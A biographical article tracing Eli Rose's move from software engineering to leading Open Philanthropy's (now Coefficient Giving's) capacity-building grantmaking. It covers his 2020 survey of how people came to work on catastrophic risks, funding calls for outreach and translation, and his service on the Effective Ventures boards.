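# Eli Rose: career from software engineering to leading capacity-building grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)

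## Education, engineering work and the move to Open Philanthropy in 2020

Eli Rose is the program director leading the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to his staff page, he oversees the team's grants, which are meant to increase the number and ability of people working to prevent disasters such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe from advanced AI.

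### The funder and its grantmakers

Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities to donors, and later became independent, according to GiveWell's blog. Most of its money came from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (Vox, *Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving, pursues more funding*, 2025). The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Open Philanthropy supplied the staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*, it worked mainly in that role for most of its history and took on other donors in earnest only from 2024. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion by the time it changed its name.

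Coefficient Giving chooses fields by how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money already goes to it, and how much additional money could achieve. Within a field such as lead poisoning, staff can compare grants by a measurable result. They can't do this for global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide, because nobody can observe a small fall in the chance of, for example, a man-made pandemic. The individual grantmaker's judgment therefore matters a good deal in these fields, where Coefficient Giving says its staff rely on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against one another by judgment.

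Helen Toner managed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process in the funder's early years. Her *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes how someone in the field often passes on a tip about an opportunity, and how the grantmaker sometimes looks for a group to carry out a particular project. The later process, described on Open Philanthropy's website, starts with a call of about an hour in which an investigator finds out whether a project might fit. Most applicants don't fill in a standard form. If the call goes well, the investigator works through the budget, goals and likely difficulties with the applicant. This typically takes one to three months and two to ten hours of the applicant's time. A small or urgent grant can take a week, and a complicated one more than nine months.

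The investigator then writes up the case and submits it to senior staff, who generally decide within a week or two. If they approve the grant, the company that employs most of the staff usually sends a formal recommendation to an outside body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs legal checks and pays the grant. This is why the funder speaks of "recommending" grants. The outside bodies almost always follow the recommendation, and had made more than 99.5% of the about 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended by the time it published the figure. After payment, the investigator checks on progress, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grantee wants a renewal.

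Program associates and senior program associates investigate grants, program officers rank above them, and a program director runs a whole program. Staff in higher grades have more freedom to act on their own judgment. In a March 2017 update, Toner set out a rule for program officers. At least half of an officer's grantmaking had to go to grants whose case senior staff understood and supported. Up to 40% could go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The officer could spend the remaining 10% at their own discretion, subject to basic checks that a grant did not create risks for the funder.

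### Oberlin, Mentor Collective and effective altruism

Rose graduated from Oberlin College in 2015, having studied computer science and creative writing. Before joining Open Philanthropy, he was director of engineering at Mentor Collective, an educational technology company in Boston. These details come from Romero (2021), *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*, a blog post in which Open Philanthropy introduced nine recent hires.

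Mentor Collective runs mentoring programs for colleges and employers. It pairs each student with a trained mentor, who may be a fellow student, a graduate of the college or someone working in the student's intended profession. The company says it was founded in 2015. In its Built In Boston profile, *Mentor Collective*, it reports more than 320,000 mentoring relationships since then, a figure that includes several years after Rose left.

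Rose has written about his engineering years only in passing. In April 2022 he posted career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Rose (2022), in *Eli Rose's Quick takes*, mentioned that he had spent three years at an early-stage startup outside EA before getting the job at Open Philanthropy. He did not name the startup, but it was almost certainly Mentor Collective, the only earlier employer on his staff pages. If so, he started there in about 2017. What he did in the two years after Oberlin is unclear.

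The advice was for students about to graduate who are deeply involved in EA, as are the friends they most admire. Rose thought such people had a decent chance of overrating jobs at EA organizations. He told them to judge a first job mainly by its "career capital", meaning the skills, connections and credentials it would give them, and for the time being to mostly set aside how much good the job itself would do. He thought EA jobs could pass this test more often than their tiny share of the world's jobs would suggest, partly because they tend to come with able, driven colleagues and partly because some skills are hard to learn anywhere else. His example was community building, which has no equivalent of Google or McKinsey where beginners can train, though he added that startup experience often carries over to it.

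Rose used his own career as an example. He wrote that his employers at the startup pushed him to work very hard, take on a lot of responsibility and produce high-quality work, and that his colleagues cared about efficiency, good management and feedback. He thought he would be "way worse" at grantmaking without those years, and less likely to have got the job. He acknowledged that his experience might not generalize, since not every startup is like that and he might have been unusually well suited to the place or unusually lucky.

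The claim about getting the job is at least consistent with how Open Philanthropy later described its hiring. Open Philanthropy (2025) reported that it relied more on work tests, which staff graded without knowing the candidate's identity, than on experience alone. Asked about his own team's vacancies in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), Rose said his impression was that the team gave previous experience less weight than many other employers do, though it still mattered. Under a system like that, three demanding years would help a candidate mostly through what he had learned. Rose has not described his application, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy hired him this way in 2020.

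In a personal note from November 2025, Rose wrote that at about 13 he wanted to be a novelist. Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* books and the comic *Watchmen* had meant a great deal to him, and he hoped to write something that would mean as much to other people. He sees his present work as growing from the same wish to live for his effect on others, but he changed his estimate of how large that effect could be. He came to believe that he could save many lives over a career just by donating on GiveWell's advice, that he could spare large numbers of chickens from suffering, and that he could join the fairly small group of people trying to do something about the dangers of new AI and bioengineering. Writing another good book seemed to matter less than any of these, "especially given there are already a lot of good novelists."

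In the same note, he wrote that he had been growing more involved with EA for about ten years. That means he started around 2015, the year he left Oberlin, so by the time he changed careers in 2020 he had probably known the movement for about five years, including all his time at the startup. He does not explain in either note how he first came across EA or why he left engineering when he did.

### The team in 2020

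Rose joined a very small team at Open Philanthropy in June 2020. Nick Beckstead had looked after the team's field part-time until Claire Zabel, a former research analyst at GiveWell, took over. Zabel (2022), an update on the team's work, dates the handover to early 2019, while her Coefficient Giving staff page has her running the team from 2018. The update is earlier and more specific. Bastian Stern also started working with Zabel in 2020, and the team committed about $26 million that year. Asya Bergal followed in April 2021. Like Rose, she had a background in software, having been a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund. She had also been a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI.

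The team has had several names. In early 2022 it was the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry especially about existential catastrophes, which would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because the loss would extend to all the generations that might have followed. Other Open Philanthropy teams with the same view funded direct attempts to reduce these dangers. Zabel's team shared their aims but worked "at one level of indirection", as Zabel and Rose (2022) put it in *Open Phil’s longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring*, by trying to bring more attention and more people to the problems.

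Capacity building, the later term, means much the same thing. It refers to funding that increases the number and ability of people working on a problem, rather than funding work on the problem itself. Rose, writing as "reallyeli" on the discussion site LessWrong, described a large part of the team's funding as aimed at "increasing the human capital and knowledge base directed at AI safety" in an undated comment (*All of reallyeli's Comments + Replies*). The career charity 80,000 Hours, one of the team's established grantees, is one example. Among other things, the team pays for full-time advisers there, who talk to people who want more useful careers. Some of those people go on to do research or policy work on the dangers.

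Zabel gave three reasons in 2022 for taking the longer route, of which the first is the most important. In her experience, most projects on long-term risks were held back by a shortage of people who shared the aims and were good at the work. If that is right, another million dollars for direct work achieves little until there is someone suitable to spend it, and finding that person is a better use of the money. Her second reason was that donors had a great deal of money to give and too few grantmakers to direct it. The third was that her team already had more promising projects than it had time to carry out.

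On this account, the shortage was of suitable people. Zabel observed that EA organizations had many more applicants than jobs but still competed hard for the few candidates who looked most promising. The argument depends heavily on who decides what "suitable" means, and here the grantmakers, their advisers and the organizations they funded decided. The team's Open Philanthropy job notice of February 2022 also called for a far larger EA community, citing an estimate that only 2,000 to 3,000 people in the world would describe themselves as significantly engaged with EA.

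Zabel also gave a good argument against separating direct and indirect funding too sharply. She came to think that excellent direct work could recruit people as effectively as recruitment programs do. One new idea in a research field can open several smaller questions that newcomers can tackle, and a new organization creates jobs for people who are ready to contribute but not to found something themselves. Visible progress also persuades outsiders that progress is possible. She added that many community builders underrated the importance of understanding the problems they were recruiting for, and risked putting good people off with clumsy explanations. She did not give up the indirect approach, but her argument implies that funding research can sometimes achieve the same thing as funding recruitment.

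Rose's first title was Effective Altruism Program Associate. In 2021, Romero described Rose's job as supporting and expanding the community of effective altruists, without mentioning AI or catastrophic risks. In the post, each new employee said what had been most interesting about the work so far. Rose said that he made grants to build EA and neighboring communities, and that he loved being in contact with their members, whom he called "driven, curious people who deeply care about understanding the world". Bergal, who had been in the job for about two months, talked about Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking and the pleasure of getting a bird's-eye view of a field.

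Rose was still a program associate in February 2022. The job notice that month listed Bergal at the same level, Stern as a senior program associate and Zabel as the only program officer. Zabel was responsible for final decisions on the team's strategy and direction in those years, and she said most of the mistakes described in her 2022 update were her own because her colleagues had joined so recently. Rose's role in particular grants is less clear. He has mentioned working on several grants to Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, but has not given their dates.

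## The 2020 survey of how people came to work on long-term risks

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on long-term risks or were interested in doing so. It wanted to learn what had led them to this work so that it could make better grants. Rose presented the findings in seven posts on the EA Forum, his first large public work for Open Philanthropy. The six posts after the introduction came out between August 23 and September 9, 2021, according to his list of posts on the forum.

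Zabel and Morgan Davis began the project in early 2020, before Rose joined, and Rose built on Davis's work. He and Zabel designed the questionnaire, Zabel managed the project, and Stern checked the data and the analysis. Rose read the responses, sorted the written answers into categories by hand and wrote the posts.

### Who took part

Only people invited by Open Philanthropy could take the survey. The team asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety research, biosecurity and community building to recommend people who seemed likely to do an unusual amount of good in their careers. It wanted people it had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017, because it cared most about the recent results of recruitment efforts. Invitees also had to know EA, or someone in it, well enough that a long list of personal questions would not seem strange.

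Open Philanthropy's methodology post gives the test for a promising career. An adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being magically barred from the field. Rose expected that advisers had interpreted this standard quite differently. Zabel then revised the list using her own judgment and the opinions of a few colleagues and other advisers.

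The team sent 242 invitations and received 217 responses (about 90%). Each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity. The team had told them to expect the survey to take two hours, but Rose later guessed that it took closer to three.

The respondents had unusually strong academic backgrounds. Rose reported in Open Philanthropy's post that 61% had studied at a university in the world's top 15, by a ranking the team compiled, and that 39% had or were pursuing a doctorate. About 44% had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with roughly 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement.

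### How the team measured influence

Rose and Zabel asked about influences in two ways, starting with open questions. Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had raised the good they expected to do above what was normal for people of similar ability and background. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. Rose counted how often each organization, writer or other item appeared among these top factors, and how many respondents mentioned it anywhere in their lists.

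Later in the questionnaire, respondents saw a list of 34 EA-related organizations, writings and discussion places. They named the three that had helped them most and rated each one they knew. Open Philanthropy's post on what helped and hindered respondents explains how Rose turned the ratings into "impact points". An answer of "slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" earned 3 and "helped a lot" earned 10, with matching negative scores for hindering. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers only three times. If a respondent ticked more than one answer for an item, Rose took the average.

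He calculated each of the four measures twice, once counting everyone equally and once weighting each respondent by a guess at how much good their career would do. Rose and Zabel did not know enough about so many people and fields to set the weights themselves, so one adviser read a summary of each person's background and career plans and proposed weights for all 217. Other advisers gave their own figures where they disagreed, and the team adjusted the numbers to a common scale and averaged them. Most respondents received less than 100, and a few received far more. Rose wrote that ranking careers like this "felt weird and risky", but he thought it worth doing because a program might help the most promising people more, or less, than it helped others.

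An invented example shows how much difference the weights can make. Anna, whose weight is 80, says the EA group at Oxford helped her, so it gets 3 points. Ben, whose weight is 20, says the same of the London group, which also gets 3 points. Carla, whose weight is also 20, ticks both "helped" and "slightly hindered" for London, so London gets the average of 3 and −1, which is 1 point. If everyone counts equally, Oxford has 3 of the 7 points, or 43%. With weights, Oxford has 80 × 3 = 240 points and London has 20 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 80, so Oxford's share is 240 out of 320, or 75%.

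The change was smaller in the real data. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together earned 44% of the unweighted points for all EA groups and 53% of the weighted points, according to Open Philanthropy's post on the groups. People who credited these groups therefore tended to have higher weights than people who credited other groups. Outsiders can't check the calculation because the team has kept the weights confidential.

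### What respondents credited

Rose named seven influences in his introduction that did well on most of the measures. They were:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), mostly through its conferences
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford
- the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked on existential risk
- the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI
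- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer

OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, did as well on some measures but much worse on others. OpenAI's high scores came from its own employees, who tended to have high weights and to rate their employer well.

The highest-scoring item on the list of 34 received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought the differences might be larger, with a few efforts plausibly more than 100 times as influential as the others. The scores don't account for what each item cost or how many people it reached, so a small program with a low score could still have been better value than a large one with a high score.

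Organizations received 60–70% of the credit on the list, writings 20–30%, and groups and other discussion places 10–20%. However, the list did not include individuals. When Rose instead used the top factors that respondents named themselves, direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit and organizations about 40%. A few people who gave advice or introductions scored as well as whole organizations, though only on this measure.

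University groups earned 64% of the unweighted points that went to EA groups and 76% of the weighted points. Rose suggested that there might be room to achieve much more at universities such as Princeton and MIT, whose groups had scored far lower than those at the four leading universities. He cautioned, however, that the groups at the leading four were older and so had had more time to influence people. He also noted that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said this role had drawn them further into EA. For them, the benefit came partly from having a job to do, which a group can offer to only a few members.

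Respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas at a median age of 20, most often through someone they knew. In Open Philanthropy's post on first contact, Rose reported that a friend, partner or relative had played some part in 79 of the 217 respondents' introductions, even if only by recommending a website. No single person had introduced more than two respondents. About 2% had first heard of these ideas through podcasts, compared with about 7% in the open EA Survey of 2020. Rose thought this was because his sample had few recent arrivals. Podcasts had become a more common route by the *EA Survey 2022*, which supports his explanation.

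Rose and Zabel also asked respondents what would have been the best age to hear about the ideas, and the average answer was about 16. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study at university. In Open Philanthropy's post on other findings, Rose acknowledged that people who now believe in EA may exaggerate how receptive they would have been as teenagers, but even allowing for this, he thought the answers made outreach to high schools look more promising.

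The survey provides less information about what put people off. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items. Items connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve human reasoning, tended to draw more negative reactions than others, although some had also helped respondents a great deal. Rose did not publish the lowest scores because he feared that readers would think worse of the organizations than the evidence justified.

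Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was more specific, though it asked a much broader group. In it, 13.2% of respondents said personal contacts had negatively influenced their involvement, and 9.6% said the same of 80,000 Hours. Both were also among the most common positive influences, probably because so many people had come across them. GiveWell helped 32.1% of respondents in the open survey but is not among the influences Rose singled out. This is unsurprising, since his team had selected people for their interest in long-term risks and GiveWell recommends charities that help people now.

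### Weaknesses of the method

Open Philanthropy mostly surveyed people who had ended up doing the kind of work it wanted them to do. A student who left EA after a bad first meeting would not have received an invitation. Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories" and expected them to reveal little about how often EA organizations drive people away. The small number of negative ratings is therefore weak evidence that the organizations did little harm.

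The advisers' choice of people could also have biased the results. If they knew more people from Oxford than from elsewhere, Oxford's group would look more effective than it was. Some advisers worked at organizations on the list, which Rose acknowledged as a possible source of bias. He expected that the team had missed many people doing valuable work, but thought it had reached a substantial fraction of a very small population. The main results hardly changed when he repeated the analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, who tended to be those the advisers knew least about. That is reassuring about the weights, but it can't correct for the absence of people the advisers had never met.

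Respondents also had difficulty remembering what had influenced them. Rose checked 50 responses in detail and found that about 20% contradicted themselves, naming an organization, piece of writing or discussion place among their top factors but then ranking a different one above it when they saw the list. Local groups came first, or tied for first, on the measures from the open questions, and fourth or seventh on the measures from the list. Rose was most suspicious of answers to the list, because someone asked whether an organization helped them may instead answer whether they like it, but a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten. He couldn't say which kind of answer was more accurate, so he recommended giving the four measures about equal weight and treating all the results with some suspicion.

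Open Philanthropy was also asking people to rate both itself and organizations it funded, and it could see who had given each answer. It ranked first or second on the measures from the list but only 13th or 15th on the others. Rose said readers should perhaps mostly ignore its ranking, partly because respondents might have credited it for its grantees' work. To encourage criticism, Open Philanthropy said in the questionnaire that even gut feelings were welcome and included a link to an anonymous form. These precautions probably helped, but respondents who worked for a grantee or hoped for a grant still had a reason to answer favorably.

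Rose ran no tests of statistical significance because he and Zabel were not experts in statistics and preferred simple methods. One reader replied that the data could support more analysis than Rose thought, because each person had rated so many items. Some of the smaller differences may well be due to chance. For example, about 4% of respondents had discovered EA through a class, compared with 2% in the open survey, but the same reader estimated that the margins of error overlap.

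### Use in grantmaking and the 2023 survey

Claire Zabel drew on research of this kind in her 2022 update to argue that the team's earlier grants were working. The team's funding commitments had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021. She wrote that enough people doing work the advisers thought promising had said that projects the team funded helped them significantly, some without being prompted. This closely matches the 2020 survey, though she also relied on analysis that the team has not published. She concluded that examining similar grants more thoroughly would seldom change the decision to fund them, which was one reason the team began to spend less time judging proposals and more time creating opportunities.

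The survey supports only part of this argument. It provides decent evidence that the projects had helped some people whom the team valued. But Zabel also said that the projects were recruiting such people "at reasonable rates", and calculating a rate requires knowing how many people took part in total. A program credited by ten respondents may have reached 50 people or 5,000. The unpublished analysis may have covered this.

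The team ran a second invitation-only survey in 2023, with about 350 respondents. Rose has described the aims and the selection of respondents in the same terms for both surveys, so the larger sample is the only clear change. Rose's Forum profile lists no similar series of posts about the 2023 survey.

Lightcone Infrastructure, a grantee, made some of the findings public in a fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, when it needed about $3 million for the next year. The appeal used both surveys to estimate Lightcone's cost-effectiveness. Rose thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong had influenced the careers of many people in AI safety. He found Lightcone's method broadly sensible but rough, and doubted that surveys like these could capture harm. He also pointed out that a donor needs to know what additional money would achieve, which is different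 from what LessWrong had already achieved. He suspected that extra spending on the site would bring diminishing returns sooner than at many other grantees, because users write most of its content.

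## Open funding calls, hiring and a charity board seat, 2021 to 2023

In March 2022, Zabel explained the team's move from judging proposals to creating opportunities. The team was by then already running open calls, which are published invitations to apply for a stated kind of funding. These covered outreach projects, university courses, scholarships and early-career support. Rose presented two of the calls on the EA Forum that August.

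### Zabel's case for the change

The team had committed more than $65 million for 2022 by the time of Zabel's update, more than in all of 2021, partly because of a few unusually large grants. Zabel warned that such totals were a poor guide to results. She thought that even among grants good enough to fund, the best tenth achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth.

Zabel spent less time on evaluation partly because of the survey results and partly because she knew the main grantees well by then, and a fifth look at an organization told her much less than the first. Since the team had less time to spare than money, she began to judge the open calls mainly by how much good work they produced per hour of the team's time, and less by the return per dollar.

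She compared scholarships with career advice from 80,000 Hours. Changing one person's career through advice takes a moderate amount of money, a little of the funder's time and a lot of an adviser's time. Doing so with a scholarship takes a lot of money and a moderate amount of the funder's time, but no adviser. One reader took this to mean that the scholarships would fail an ordinary cost-effectiveness test. Zabel replied that she would have funded at least many of them anyway, because 80,000 Hours could not use unlimited money for advising.

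Zabel worried about "measurability bias", the temptation to favor projects with impressive numbers or famous names over careful help for a few exceptional people. She expected this to get worse as the team grew, because she would know fewer projects well and have to rely more on metrics and trust. She noticed herself flinching from very pessimistic forecasts about advanced AI, which she found frightening but largely plausible. She said she would become much more pessimistic about much of the team's work if the EA and longtermist community showed no early signs of faster growth within a year or two.

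She considered slow hiring one of her mistakes and thought she should have taken slightly more risks on candidates. The hiring notice she and Rose published in February 2022 offered four kinds of role, with room for several hires in each, and $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. They described a small team "with access to a lot of money" and argued that if transformative technology might arrive soon, a few years' delay in building the relevant fields would matter a great deal. The team had four members at the time and eight by October 2023.

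### The outreach call

Zabel and Bergal had opened a call for outreach and community-building projects in 2021. Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reported on its first year and took questions from readers. The team had received 94 applications (93 by another count in the same post), of which about 24 seemed unrelated to EA or longtermism. Of the other 70, it funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to two smaller EA funds. One applicant withdrew, and one application was still undecided. The grants totaled more than $5 million, averaging somewhat over $200,000 each.

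Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, rather than money, limited the program. This matches Zabel's diagnosis, although the team turned down more relevant applications than it funded.

He picked his examples for variety:

- *Asterisk*, a quarterly magazine of ideas from in and around EA
- the Eon Essay Contest, in which students wrote about Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, for scholarship money
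- the Apollo Fellowship, a summer program that introduced young competitive debaters to subjects such as AI and longtermism
- translations of introductory EA material into Portuguese and Japanese

Rose did not say which of these grants he investigated. He said a colleague handled the withdrawn application, which suggests that Rose handled at least some of the others.

Applicants initially needed to submit only a project description of under 750 words. Someone with a half-formed idea could ask for a "planning grant" to spend up to three months developing it. Rose also offered 15-minute video calls to anyone with questions. In the comments, a reader asked whether he would consider projects for mid-career professionals in technology. He said he would, but that he could tell little from that description alone about whether a project was worth funding. When another reader asked about diversity,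 Rose said the team wanted more of it along many lines, and that he and his colleagues had recently been particularly excited about outreach in non-Western and non-English-speaking countries.

### The translation call

Six days later he announced such a program. In *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, Rose and Waldmann (2022) offered to pay for translations into most languages with more than five million speakers, and named 13 they especially wanted, including French, Russian, Arabic and Vietnamese. Their suggested texts included *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, courses on AI safety and AI governance, the 80,000 Hours website, and essays by Singer and Bostrom. Rose chose some of these texts because many respondents to the team's survey had credited them. He left out books because they involve negotiating with a publisher.

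Rose asked readers to think of a translator as a miniature copy of the author. An author spends some hours writing an essay, and people then read it for years. A French translation takes less effort and will probably have fewer readers, but it still has some fraction of the original's effect. The translator can also wait to see which one essay in ten, or in a hundred, turned out best. Rose acknowledged that somebody still has to get the translation to readers, and that people who don't speak English have trouble finding jobs and events in EA. But they also have fewer chances to come across the ideas elsewhere, so a translation may deserve more of the credit for what they go on to do.

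Rose recommended that applicants hire professional translators and check their work, because one reviewer can oversee several translators. Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, had tried this on a small scale in Portuguese. Costa assessed the translations blind and found the best professional ones about as good as the best by bilingual EA members. Rose pointed out that one person's view of a small sample is not much evidence.

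Several readers objected to parts of the plan. Joseph Lemien argued that Rose and Waldmann should look for trained translators, since speaking two languages doesn't qualify anyone to translate. Rose answered that recognizing a good translation is a separate skill from producing one, and that he could spot a bad English translation of a French work without knowing French. He thought the translations had to convey the ideas accurately, but that insisting on literary quality would cost too much.

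A reader called Samin, who was working on Russian translations of EA material, said that translations often read well but contained serious mistakes that most people did not notice. Google Translate had made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent in a test passage. Rose's French example doesn't address this problem, because a reader who sees only the English can detect clumsy sentences but not a fluent error. A bilingual reviewer can find such errors, but only by checking the translation against the original line by line. Samin's group eventually hired two translators from the EA and LessWrong communities, which gives some support to Rose's view that enthusiasts can do the work.

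Rose also responded to Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had argued in 2018 that most translation should wait until EA had reached a few key experts in each language in person. Rose agreed that political caution made sense for some languages, but saw no reason to keep waiting with French, Spanish or Japanese, and noted that Todd had since become more favorable to expansion. When Akash Kulgod asked why the list had no Indian languages, Rose said it was not meant to exclude any.

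Javier Prieto suggested delaying funding for some randomly chosen languages to measure what the program achieved. Rose thought the downsides of a delay were too great, and that there were too few languages, differing in too many ways, to learn anything from the comparison. Rose is probably right about the statistics, but without the comparison, the team had to judge the program from what it knew about individual grants.

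The call at first accepted people who could spare five hours a week, but Rose and Waldmann raised the minimum to 20 in March 2023. In November 2023 the team stopped funding part-time translators, saying it no longer had the capacity. It had made around 40 grants worth about $950,000, an average of about $24,000 each. It now wanted people who would work on translation full-time and supervise paid translators. Dozens of small grants take a lot of staff time for the money involved, so the decision fits the standard Zabel set in 2022. Translation funding continued in other forms. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects* puts the total at about $1,766,000 by April 2025, with Hindi among the languages.

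### The board of Effective Ventures

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had financed many EA projects, collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost promised grants, and Rose helped run the effort. In replies on the Forum, Rose encouraged anyone affected to apply if they worked on biosecurity, AI risk or community building, even if they still had plenty of money.

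The collapse also caused financial and legal problems for Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and Britain that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours and other projects. The projects had no legal existence of their own, and before the collapse their leaders reported directly to the two boards. Afterwards, each charity appointed an interim chief executive because, as *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* explains, no single project could handle the problems FTX had left. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa* show the American charity's liabilities rising from $1.3 million in June 2022 to $36.3 million a year later, then falling to $5.1 million by June 2024. They also list Bankman-Fried as a former member of its board.

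Rose joined the American board as an unpaid trustee in spring 2023. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (Robinson, Ross and Beckstead, 2023) announced on April 17 that he and Zach Robinson, the charity's interim chief executive, had been elected. It also reported that Rebecca Kagan had resigned because she disagreed with the boards' strategy over the previous few months. One reader pointed out that every remaining trustee was a current or former employee of Open Philanthropy, EA's largest donor, and asked whether the board had considered the conflict of interest. Another thought it was right for such a small board to find two people quickly during a crisis and search more widely later.

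The wider search went slowly. Nick Beckstead, the board's chair, left on August 23, 2023. Rose and lincolnq (Lincoln Quirk, a trustee of the British charity) explained in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023) that Beckstead had stayed out of all business related to FTX since the collapse, and that so many other decisions depended on what had happened with FTX that he could no longer contribute enough. A commenter asked why it had taken more than nine months to replace someone in that position during a crisis. In a separate reply about recruitment, Rose said that the boards had put the search "a bit on the backburner" while they settled strategy questions, and had less time for it than expected. The tax filings name Rose as chair until February 2024, so he probably took over from Beckstead.

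Choosing a chief executive for CEA was one of the board's larger decisions in this period. West, Rose and colleagues (2023) announced the choice of Zach Robinson on December 28 in *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*. Zabel, who was Rose's superior at Open Philanthropy and a trustee of the British charity, had served on the three-person search committee, which considered hundreds of people, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023). The American board formally made the choice, and Robinson took no part in it, according to a footnote in West, Rose and colleagues (2023). Robinson had previously been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Two employees of Open Philanthropy, a CEA funder, thus helped to select a former colleague to run CEA, and the stated precaution covered only Robinson.

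Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity whose board Rose joined next, has made the fullest public statement about his conflict of interest. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) discloses that Rose and Zabel had "significant influence over some of the funding decisions" that Open Philanthropy made about the charity's projects. Open Philanthropy gave the charity £7.1 million that year, about 59% of its income, and £14.4 million the year before. The charity keeps a register of conflicts, asks trustees to declare any at the start of each board meeting, and requires new trustees to sign a declaration of interests.

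These are ordinary precautions, and how well they work depends on what trustees do after declaring a conflict. According to the accounts, another trustee, Patrick Gruban, took no part in decisions about grants to a German organization he had helped to lead, but the accounts include no similar statement about Rose. It is also unclear whether he recused himself at Open Philanthropy when colleagues considered grants to Effective Ventures projects, many of which were in his own team's field.

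Rose moved from the EV US board to the EV UK board in early 2024. Gledhill (2024) announced the move on February 7 in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, and Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* dates his British appointment to February 9. In late March, *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board* reported that Rose was still due to complete the move "in the near future", so he seems to have served on both boards for at least several weeks.

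Rose's job as a trustee in Britain was largely to close the charity down. The trustees had decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organization, and 80,000 Hours completed its separation in March 2025. The charity also sold Wytham Abbey, a conference venue it had bought in 2022, for £6 million, after writing down its value by £8.6 million. Rose was still one of three trustees in early 2026.

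### A new name and the October 2023 question session

By autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy had renamed its Longtermism team the Global Catastrophic Risks team. Zabel's part of it, which Rose had called Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth a year earlier, became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. In a question session that Cotra and colleagues held that October, a staff member explained that people don't need to accept longtermist philosophy to work on the dangers of AI or engineered diseases, and said the new name did not imply any specific change of strategy. Open Philanthropy had already used "global catastrophic risks" for this part of its work in 2015, and returned to it after surveying opinion on a few possible names.

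In the 2022 outreach call, Rose listed recruitment for AI safety as one of several kinds of project he wanted to see. In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised a new post devoted to such recruitment, because the team was receiving a large and growing number of applications in that area. It also advertised a new post for university groups, which had done well in the 2020 survey.

Rose took part in the session as a senior program associate, one grade above his position in February 2022. Zabel was by then a program director and still led the team. One participant doubted that taking a job at Open Philanthropy could make much difference, because with so many good applicants, the next in line would probably do nearly as well. Rose disagreed. He said that in the hiring rounds he had seen for his team, it would often have hired nobody "if the top 1-3 candidates just vanished", and that some rounds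 had ended without a hire. Ajeya Cotra, who led the funder's technical AI safety work, reported much the same from about four rounds of her own.

Rose granted that this might seem odd, and he tentatively guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high in the past. He thought uncertainty about strategy was one cause, since a team that doesn't know what it will need next looks for people with a wide range of skills. Zabel had come to a similar view of her own hiring the year before. Open Philanthropy saw a wide gap between its first choices and the rest, but it did not hire the others, so we can't know how they would have performed.

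## Leading the capacity-building team since 2024

Zabel stopped leading the team a few months after that session. On February 1, 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced in *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team* that she had decided to step down after more than five years. She had been looking for a chance to explore other work for about a year, and Berger said her team had grown and matured enough to make that possible. Rose became a program officer and took over as interim leader while Open Philanthropy searched for a permanent one.

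About a week later, Rose joined the British board of Effective Ventures, so he was a trustee of the charity while leading a team that funded some of its projects.

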